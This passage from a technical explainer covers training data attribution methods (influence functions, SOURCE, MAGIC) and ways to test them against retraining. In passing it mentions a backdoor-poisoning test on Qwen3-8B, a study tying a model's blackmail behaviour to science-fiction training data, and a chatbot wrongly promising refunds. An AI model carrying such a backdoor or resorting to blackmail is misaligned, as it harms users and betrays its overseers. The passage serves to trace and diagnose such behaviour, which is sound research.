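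Schioppa and colleagues measured the gap directly, since an upper bound doesn't show that real runs diverge this way. They continued training from a checkpoint twice, with the same batches and random choices, but gave 16 examples extra weight in one run. They did this for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and for a ResNet image classifier. In both, the gap grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

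They then tested how long influence scores stay useful. From a checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training, and at each step compared the changes in test loss with the scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only 0.3 and faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for T5 and a vision transformer. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one didn't help.

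The recursion's predictions fail when the two runs get far enough apart to have different curvatures. Exponential growth alone doesn't cause this, since with a constant curvature of −1 a disturbance grows exponentially and the recursion still predicts it exactly. Take the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, which has a hilltop at 0 with curvature −1 and minima at 1 and −1. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there. A run that starts at 0.0001 has moved to 1 after 200 steps, while the recursion, calculated along the first run, predicts about 19,000.

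Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate these methods over a limited number of fine-tuning steps, not against retraining from scratch. This is reasonable for the scores they tested, but too strong as a rule for all trajectory methods. They calculated the scores before the extra training began, so the scores contained no information about the curvature at later steps. A method that follows those steps could stay accurate for longer.

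### Repairing a mistake in a few steps

Schioppa and colleagues propose using the scores to correct wrong predictions through short fine-tuning runs, since the scores predict short runs best. They find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, change their labels to the correct answer for the test input, and fine-tune on them for at most 50 steps. Alternatively, they fine-tune on the 50 examples that most oppose the prediction, with the labels unchanged.

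Both versions corrected BERT's mistakes much more often than relabelling random examples did. For the image classifier, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2%. Fine-tuning on the opposing examples didn't work there, because only 54% of them had the label that the correction needed.

In a smaller test on toxic comments, they matched 14 wrong predictions with influential training examples that looked mislabelled. Correcting a prediction took three steps on average and left 98.1% of other predictions unchanged. When they swapped the training examples between the wrong predictions, correction took 5.1 steps on average and left 96.3% unchanged. The matched examples evidently help repair the model, but, as with rewriting responses, a successful repair is weak evidence about what caused the mistake.

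### SOURCE

Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step of training. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters. They therefore developed SOURCE, an approximation that needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient, the curvature and the learning rate as constant within each segment.

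Consider one direction with curvature σ, in a segment of K steps with learning rate η. SOURCE multiplies any change from earlier segments by e^(−ηKσ). For an example with average gradient g in this direction, in a dataset of N examples, removing it during this segment adds a change of

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\cdot g$$

An influence function has 1/σ in place of the middle factor. The table compares them for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1:

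| Curvature σ | Share of an earlier change that remains | SOURCE's factor | Influence function's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.5 | 100 |

The two methods agree in the steep direction, where training has had time to converge. In the flat direction, an influence function predicts the shift that would eventually occur, while SOURCE predicts the part that occurs within 100 steps. Damping the influence function with λ = 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, gives a factor of 9.1, nearly the same as SOURCE. This gives users a reason to choose a particular amount of damping, which they would otherwise have to tune by hand.

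Unlike an influence function, SOURCE can also separate stages of training. If a model trains on general text and then on conversations, the effect of removing a story from the first stage is the change at the end of that stage multiplied by the fraction of it that remains after the second.

Bae and colleagues usually ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments and used EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function. SOURCE generally had higher linear datamodeling scores than TracIn and influence functions, on models of up to 120 million parameters. Its advantage was clearest for networks trained for only three epochs and for networks trained on two datasets in turn. Every method's score dropped sharply when only one example was removed, probably in part because retraining is noisy.

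### MAGIC

SOURCE estimates an average over the random order of the data. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the exact derivative for one run with a fixed seed.

Running the recursion forwards takes a separate calculation for each training example. MAGIC works backwards from the behaviour measure, which takes one calculation per query and gives scores for all the examples together. For plain stochastic gradient descent, it works as follows:

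1. Start with Δ = ∇B, the slope of the behaviour measure at the final parameters.
2. Go to the last training step and give each example z in its batch the score (η/|b|) ∇L(z;θ)ᵀΔ.
3. Replace Δ with (I − ηH)Δ, move back one step, and repeat until the start of the run.

An example's total score is the estimated effect of removing it. In a long run, the last step contributes −0.4 to the score for the 12, and each earlier step contributes 0.8 times as much as the step after it, so the total approaches −2.

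The calculation uses the parameters from each training step, starting with the last, and storing all of them would take too much space. MAGIC stores the parameters from a few steps and recomputes the rest by repeating parts of the run. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

MAGIC achieved the rank correlations reported earlier for random 1% removals, 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, which the earlier methods got wrong by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the derivative describes only small changes in the examples' weights.

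Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result with their own implementation in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387 and EK-FAC 0.257. The test followed Ilyas and Engstrom's setup. Its fixed seed favours MAGIC over SOURCE, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

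Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC to score individual tokens by their effect on a seven-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The training was again fine-tuning, and it updated only a small set of added parameters.

For a model the size of Tice and colleagues', one MAGIC query would take 60,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, as much compute as three to five retrainings. Retraining would be better for testing whether science fiction as a whole caused the blackmail, since that means removing one large set of documents. MAGIC would be more useful for finding candidates among millions of documents. Either method would require the original training data and its order. Outsiders with only a released model could at most trace the effects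 of the data they used to fine-tune it themselves.

### Smooth training

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth in the data weights. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and for those even an exact derivative is of little use. One cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The square root is very steep near zero, with a slope of 500,000 at an average of 10⁻¹², so a tiny change in the data weights can greatly change the update. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom added 10⁻⁶ to the average before taking the root, which reduces the slope at that point to about 500.

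Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. This often makes the rest of the run smooth, but it leaves out the effect of all the data used in those first steps. Both workarounds are only available for new runs, because the training of an existing model can't be changed.

### Long runs and other seeds

Ilyas and Engstrom's tests used short training runs. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, trained for only 600 steps. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on longer runs in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then attributed the models' performance on two-step problems of a kind that wasn't in the training data.

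MAGIC was used to attribute the whole 30,518-step training run of a model with 86 million parameters. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, and the usual 32-bit floating-point numbers can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

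Attributing only 100 steps at a time worked much better. In four 100-step windows from the training of a larger model, the typical correlation was at least 0.86, and in three it was at least 0.99. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave correlations near zero on the same tests, which is good evidence that following the steps matters. For the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 in a 400-step window. Lee and colleagues changed the batch size along with the number of steps, so this result doesn't establish how long a window can be.

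Fixing the seed also limits how far the results generalise. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would in principle recover the average effect, but because the rankings differ so much, this might take a great many seeds, each requiring three to five training runs.

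Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average scores were close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of its 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. This may be partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test. For the science-fiction claim, a near-zero average score for the stories would therefore not show that the category was unimportant.

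### Many queries at once

MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, so attributing 500 answers separately takes 500 backward passes through training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this compute. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of the queries. The method measures a small number of combinations and approximates each query's scores as closely as those measurements allow, which takes an additional forward pass for each combination.

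Their method SPELL chooses combinations that give every query similar importance. The table shows its linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries when they removed a random 1% of the data:

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model fine-tuned on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With 50 passes, random combinations scored 0.25 and 0.32, so choosing them carefully helps. Still, SPELL's score is well under half of MAGIC's, though it uses only a tenth of the passes. A second method, MAGE, reproduces the full table of scores more closely than SPELL but predicts retraining less well, because the queries with the largest effects dominate its choice of combinations.

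Someone studying a general tendency may not need either method. The average of a behaviour measure over 500 prompts is a single combination of queries, so one pass of MAGIC gives its exact derivative.

### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of trajectory methods into three kinds. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained. Algorithm errors come from approximations, chiefly using a derivative to predict the effect of removing an example entirely. System errors, which come from rounding and other hardware effects, were comparatively small.

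The largest configuration error they identify is the optimiser. Most trajectory formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, so removing an example from one step also changes the size and direction of later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows these averages as well, called AdamW-influence. They compared it with the older formula, SGD-influence, by removing examples from single training steps and finishing the run. The table gives rank correlations with the actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

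| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
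| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case and roughly doubled the correlation for the language models. The learning rate mattered just as much. For Llama 3.2-1B, multiplying it by 12 reduced the correlation from 0.665 to 0.276. Larger steps take the altered run further from the original one, where the derivative is less accurate.

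These errors also accumulate over the training steps after the removal. In the two MNIST networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in late batches almost perfectly, even at the highest learning rate, but ranked those in earlier batches less well. If the same holds for large language models, attributions will be least reliable for documents seen early in pretraining. Deng and colleagues blame the derivative for nearly all the error that remains after correcting for the optimiser. The efficient version of SGD-influence also approximates the curvature, which may add to the error.

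They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors on the MNIST networks, so they could help an investigator decide which scores to distrust. The method hasn't been tested on a language model.

### When unrolling and influence functions agree

In the three-number model, unrolling settled on the influence function's answer of −2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. As training continues, the change that unrolling calculates converges to the influence function's estimate, plus a part that lies entirely in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, but it has other conditions:

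- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training can still travel any distance. A rate of 1/t at step t would work.
- The gradients and curvature are bounded and don't change too abruptly, and neither the parameters nor the calculated change grows without limit.
- Training converges to a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the calculated change grows without limit, as in the hilltop example.
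- At the minimum, the example's own gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- Curvatures that aren't zero stay clearly above zero, and gradient descent from nearby points converges quickly enough.

The part in the flat directions depends on the path of training, so an influence function can't recover it. In the concrete network mentioned earlier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this part hardly affected the predictions. The correlation between the two methods' estimates reached about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. A language model that sees each document once and stops well before a minimum is far from these conditions, so the two methods may disagree considerably about it.

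Agreement between them also doesn't mean that either predicts the effect of deleting an example. In the two-parameter model, only example B affects θ₂, and it pulls θ₂ toward 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both examples in every batch, unrolling estimates that removing B changes θ₂ by −0.39 after 10 steps and by −0.0003 after 100. The actual changes are −0.65 and almost exactly −1. The derivative falls to zero because, given enough steps, even a tiny weight on B brings θ₂ to 1. Removing B sets its weight to zero, so θ₂ stays at its starting value of 0.

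## Checking an attribution against what retraining shows

Retraining the two-parameter model takes almost no time, so we could see that unrolling had missed nearly all of example B's effect. Developers can't repeat that check for every example in a large training set. Instead, they test an attribution method on a sample of removals, or on cases where they already know which data caused the behaviour. The strongest tests compare the method's predictions with the behaviour of many retrained models, while the weakest only check whether the top-ranked texts look relevant.

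### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the order of retraining results. Researchers draw m random subsets of the training data, often halves, and train R models on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores, and

$$\text{LDS} = \operatorname{rank\,corr}_{\,j=1,\dots,m}\left(\sum_{i \in S_j} a_i,\;\; \bar f_R(S_j)\right)$$

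where aᵢ is the score for including example i and f̄_R(S_j) is the average behaviour of the R models trained on subset S_j. Researchers usually average the result over many queries.

If a method predicts losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four subsets and retraining gives 2.0, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.9, the method has swapped the middle two and scores 0.8. Predictions of 100, 200, 300 and 400 would also score 0.8. A high score shows that a method can rank random removals by their effect on the loss, but not that it predicts the size of those effects.

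Run-to-run noise limits how high the score can go. Let V_D be the variance in expected behaviour between subsets, and V_R the variance between runs on the same subset. Even a method that predicts every subset's expected behaviour perfectly has a correlation with the measured averages of only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V_D}{V_D + V_R/R}}$$

If the data explains a quarter of the variance between single runs, V_R is three times V_D:

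| Runs per subset | Highest possible correlation | Training runs for 100 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10,000 |

These are ordinary correlations. For bell-shaped outcomes, the ceilings for rank correlations are slightly lower, at 0.48 for one run and 0.87 for ten.

A method that correlates at 0.4 with single runs is at 80% of the ceiling, so its correlation with the true average effects is about 0.8. With ten runs per subset, the same method would reach about 0.70. So scores from experiments with different numbers of seeds aren't comparable unless the researchers also report the ceiling. Fixing the seed removes run-to-run noise and raises the ceiling to 1, which helps explain MAGIC's score of 0.96.

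Researchers can estimate the ceiling from the runs they already have. They split each subset's ten runs into two groups of five, average each group, and correlate the two averages across subsets. In this case the correlation r would be about 0.63. The reliability of the ten-run average is 2r/(1 + r), or about 0.77, and the ceiling is its square root, about 0.88.

The number of subsets also limits how precisely we can estimate the correlation. With 100 subsets, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a different 100 could easily have given 0.4 or 0.6. Averaging over many queries reduces this error less than we might expect, because we use the same retrained models for every query.

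Jiao notes that computing the score requires hundreds of retrainings and considers it infeasible for all but smaller language models. If each run takes four minutes, 1,000 runs take less than three GPU-days. For a model the size of Tice and colleagues', 1,000 runs would take 20 million chip-hours.

### Why chosen removals are harder to predict

People who use attribution usually want to remove the top-ranked examples, and rarely a random half of the data. A good score on random subsets doesn't guarantee good predictions of what happens when the top-ranked examples are removed.

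If half of 10,000 examples each raise the behaviour measure by one unit and the other half each lower it by one, removing a random half typically changes the measure by about 50 units, because most of the effects cancel. Removing all the examples that raise it would lower it by 5,000 units if the effects added up, which is a hundred times the typical change in the random test. The effects may stop adding up long before the change gets that large.

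Retraining on random subsets rarely reveals redundancy. If any one of ten copies of a document is enough to cause a behaviour, a test that uses 100 random halves of the training data has only a 9% chance of including a half with none of the copies. An attribution method could therefore give all ten copies a score of zero and do almost as well on the test, even though removing them together would eliminate the behaviour.

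Additive scores can make the opposite mistake by over-counting near-duplicates, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out. The paper proposes choosing examples one at a time, by how much each would reduce uncertainty about the query given those already chosen. A second copy of a chosen example then adds little, so the list is more varied and probably more useful to read. But someone who removes only the listed examples may leave the second copy in the training data.

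Picking the highest-scoring examples also favours those whose scores are too high. If the errors in the scores are as large as the real differences between examples, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the top-ranked examples' true effects average half their scores. A rank correlation wouldn't reveal this overestimate, because it compares only the order of the examples.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

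The direct test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with models trained without the same number of random examples. A stricter control removes the documents that a simple text search finds. A common choice is BM25, a search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

If the behaviour changes more than it does in the control, the removed group mattered under this training procedure. The result doesn't show that every member of the group mattered, or that the list was complete. In Li and colleagues' backdoor test on Qwen3-8B, for example, one list missed a quarter of the poisoned examples, but removing the examples on it still disabled the attack. If nothing changes, either the ranking was wrong or similar examples lower in the ranking were enough to sustain the behaviour.

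Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used this test to compare ways of scoring documents. Most methods use the gradient of a document's average loss over all its tokens, where the loss on a token is −log p and p is the probability the model gave it. Yu and colleagues replaced this with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

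$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

For a token with p = 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% as large as the new one. If that token states the fact the model learned, it adds very little to the usual score. Where a method allowed it, scores were also averaged over only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, instead of all tokens.

They tested the changes on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that links facts to the training texts that state them. They removed each method's top-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. At the largest removal, the drops were:

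| Method | Usual scoring | Changed scoring |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, which uses compressed gradients | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Grad-Dot, the plain product of two gradients | 7% | 23% |

The changed scores clearly found more important groups of documents. But they no longer estimate the effect of slightly reweighting a document, because the model was trained on the usual loss. They may work better because they can still credit a document like example B, which the model already fits.

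Researchers can also train on the top-ranked examples instead of removing them. Jiao selected instruction data for Llama 3 8B separately for three target tasks. On all three, the data chosen by gradient similarity and by LESS, the version of TracIn for language models, led to lower scores than the average of three random selections, despite both methods using 11 times as much computation. The differences were often small compared with those between the random selections, so the results are better evidence that the methods didn't help than that they did harm. A method based on the model's internal activations beat the random average by 2.2 points on one task and 1.3 on another, and matched it on the third.

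### Planting examples with a known effect

Researchers can also plant data that teaches a model something it would not otherwise have learned, and check whether an attribution method ranks that data highly. This needs few training runs, but at least one should leave out the planted data, to confirm that the data caused the behaviour.

Jiao made this comparison in DATE-LM. Adding fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless conversations made models behave unsafely more often. The attribution methods, using Llama-3.1-8B, then had to find the unsafe examples. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe responses to similar requests, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

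| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often ranked refusals alongside the unsafe examples. Training on a refusal makes a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, so an accurate estimate of its effect would put it near the bottom. The scores apparently reflected topic and style more than effect. Even so, retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the models safer.

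Yu and colleagues built a benchmark that varies one property of the planted data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, each described in 1 to 50 documents. The test questions used a format that appeared in none of those documents. Recall was the share of a fact's N documents that ranked in the top N.

As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which were documents in the same format as the questions but about irrelevant functions, and TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive. Using log-odds and top-token averaging together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setting with 50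 documents per fact and distractors, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

However, recall doesn't measure whether a method's counterfactual estimates are accurate. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing, so a method that measured leave-one-out effects perfectly could fail this test. Some of the decline with redundancy may therefore occur because the methods estimate something other than what the benchmark measures. The distractors may also have helped the model answer, since they were the only training documents in the question format. Retraining without them would show whether they did.

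### Retrieving texts that look relevant

The weakest test is to check whether the top-ranked texts are about the same subject as the query. Sharing words with the query is neither necessary nor sufficient for a text to affect the answer.

Text search has often done better on fact-tracing benchmarks for this reason. Jiao reduced the shared wording by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 then found 31.3% of the supporting texts in its top 50, and gradient similarity found 62.6%. Jiao concludes that attribution consistently beats simpler methods in this setup. The results for this model support that conclusion less strongly, because similarity of internal activations found 62.5%, and Grad-Dot found 22.6%, fewer than BM25.

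### A controlled study of pretraining

*Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, combines retrieval with retraining. Its team trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained a second model without the sentences containing that phenomenon. They tested both models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

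The table gives accuracy with all the data, then without the relevant sentences:

| Phenomenon | Example pair | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
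| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |

At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell for all four phenomena, which is good evidence that the removed sentences mattered. But the team trained only one model per condition, and the two models in each pair saw their data in different orders, so some answers would have changed even if no sentences had been removed.

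The team attributed a correct answer to the removed sentences if only the full model got it right. At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lost 354 correct answers on reflexives but gained 103. If random changes were about equally common in both directions, more than a quarter of the 354 losses were unrelated to the removed sentences. For negative polarity items, filtering lost 33 correct answers and gained 1, so nearly all of those losses were probably due to the removal.

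For the attributable answers, the team tested whether three methods could recover the removed sentences from a sample of five million. GradSim compares gradients without any curvature correction, TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the layer-by-layer approximation described earlier. For each pair, they subtracted a training sentence's score for the ungrammatical version from its score for the grammatical one. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the phenomenon, at 5.6 billion tokens:

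| Phenomenon | Attributable answers | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. Many of its other top-ranked sentences were related to the phenomenon, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself". Some sentences counted as misses may have been relevant, because the filter for wh-islands caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a manual check.

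BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, but this was almost automatic because the filter searched for reflexive words such as "himself", and the paired test sentences differed in exactly that word. BM25 matched the best attribution method on wh-islands and did worse on the other two phenomena.

For reflexives, the methods recovered more of the relevant sentences in models trained on less data. But at 68 million tokens, removing those sentences didn't lower accuracy. On reflexives and wh-islands, the methods did only slightly better on attributable answers than on others. Both results suggest that the scores partly measure resemblance to the query, whether or not the model learned from the text.

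Subtracting the ungrammatical version's score was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. For the other two phenomena and for facts, using only the correct sentence's score worked nearly as well. This matters because someone investigating a model's behaviour often has no matching wrong answer to subtract.

Facts were harder to isolate. The team used a benchmark of 7,731 facts and kept those whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both entities. If either entity was uncommon, they also removed sentences containing only that entity.

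| Training data | Facts tested | Accuracy, full → filtered | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Best share of relevant sentences in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text, 5.6B tokens | 601 | 18.8% → 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8B tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% → 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

The filtered models still correctly answered more than half of the facts that the full models had learned. They may have learned these facts from wording the filter missed, or guessed them from general patterns. Some of the gains occurred because removing sentences about Warsaw made it a less likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

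On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Many of the top-ranked sentences were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

The study didn't retrain without the sentences that the methods ranked highest, so it can't show whether the related ones mattered. *Under the Influence* cites an experiment by William Dai and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. For 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the most influential sentences that their filters had not matched. Accuracy fell more than when they removed an equal number at random, so at least some of the indirect evidence contributed to accuracy.

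### Agreement between methods

Someone who can't retrain might run several methods and trust a result they share. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how often methods agree. They compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents in each case.

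Methods mostly agreed with others in the same family. For example, the rankings from gradient-based and embedding-based methods were almost uncorrelated. The patterns were similar across models and datasets, so they probably weren't specific to one setup.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families, and across families it exceeded 0.65 only between shared-word and embedding methods. They suggest that methods with uncorrelated rankings can still substitute for one another if this accuracy is high, as it was for gradient similarity and a method that also uses the Hessian. But they fitted a separate weight for each query, and the weight could be negative, so a method would perfectly predict another that ranked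 every pair in the opposite order. High accuracy with a correlation near zero may mean that two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite orders on others, which would make them poor substitutes for each other.

None of these comparisons involved retraining, so they don't show which methods are right. Agreement within a family is weak evidence, because related methods share many approximations. Agreement across families is stronger evidence, but gradient-based methods and word-overlap methods can both respond to repeated phrases that had little effect on the model.

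### When someone wants a particular answer

Attribution scores may be used to decide who gets paid or blamed, which gives people a reason to influence them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which ten participants keep their data private and send only model updates to a server, which scores each participant by how much its updates improve the shared model. The participant ranked last could rise to second place in one image-classification test, and to between fourth and seventh in eight others, by adding a little artificial data to its own training. A common check for unusual updates almost never detected the manipulation.

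The manipulation only roughly preserved the shared model's accuracy, though Gao and colleagues describe it as preserved. Compared with training without the manipulation, accuracy fell by about four percentage points in one test and rose by seven in another. Where it rose, the higher attribution score may have partly reflected a real improvement. Even an accurate counterfactual score can therefore be a bad basis for payment if participants can earn more by making up data than by collecting it.

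Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Low agreement between methods makes this easier. If a document has no effect and a method ranks it at random, it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. With four unrelated methods, the chance that at least one puts it there is 19%. Trying each method with three behaviour measures could raise this to 46%. An honest analyst who keeps adjusting the method until the results look sensible can also end up selecting a chance result.

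Analysts can prevent most of this by choosing the method, behaviour measure, queries and removal size before they see any scores. If they need to compare methods first, they can choose one using one set of removals and test it on another.

### A checklist, applied to an invented claim

Imagine a company reports that 400 forum posts caused its support chatbot to promise refunds to customers who weren't entitled to them. K-FAC ranked these posts highest among 200,000 fine-tuning examples. Three models fine-tuned on all the data made such promises in 10%, 12% and 14% of test chats. The rates were 4%, 5% and 6% for three models fine-tuned without the posts, and 9% for one model fine-tuned without 400 random examples.

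| What to check | The refund claim |
|---|---|
| Does the claim specify the behaviour, the removal and the training process? | Yes. The company counted wrong promises, deleted 400 posts and repeated fine-tuning with new seeds. |
| Is it about one model or the training procedure? | The wording is about the existing chatbot, but the runs measure an average for the procedure. |
| Is the effect larger than run-to-run noise? | Yes. The average fell by seven points, and the standard deviation within each group was two points or less. |
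| Is there a suitable control? | Only partly. One random removal gave 9%, which could be noise, and no run removed other posts about refunds. |
| Did the company use new queries for the test? | No. It used the same 100 chats to rank the posts and to measure the effect. |
| Could similar data have hidden or changed the effect? | Possibly. The company didn't look for copies of the posts elsewhere in the data. |
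| Does the report list every method and measure tried? | No. It mentions only K-FAC. |
| Does the evidence cover single examples or only the group? | Only the group. No run removed a single post. |

The company can reasonably say that removing these 400 posts lowered the rate of wrong promises from about 12% to 5% in its test chats. It can't yet say that each post contributed, or that K-FAC found anything a search for "refund" would have missed. Three more runs, each without 400 other posts about refunds, would help settle the second point if the company tests all the models on new chats. If the rate also fell to about 5% in those runs, the company would have evidence that posts about refunds cause the problem, but no evidence that these 400 matter more than the others.
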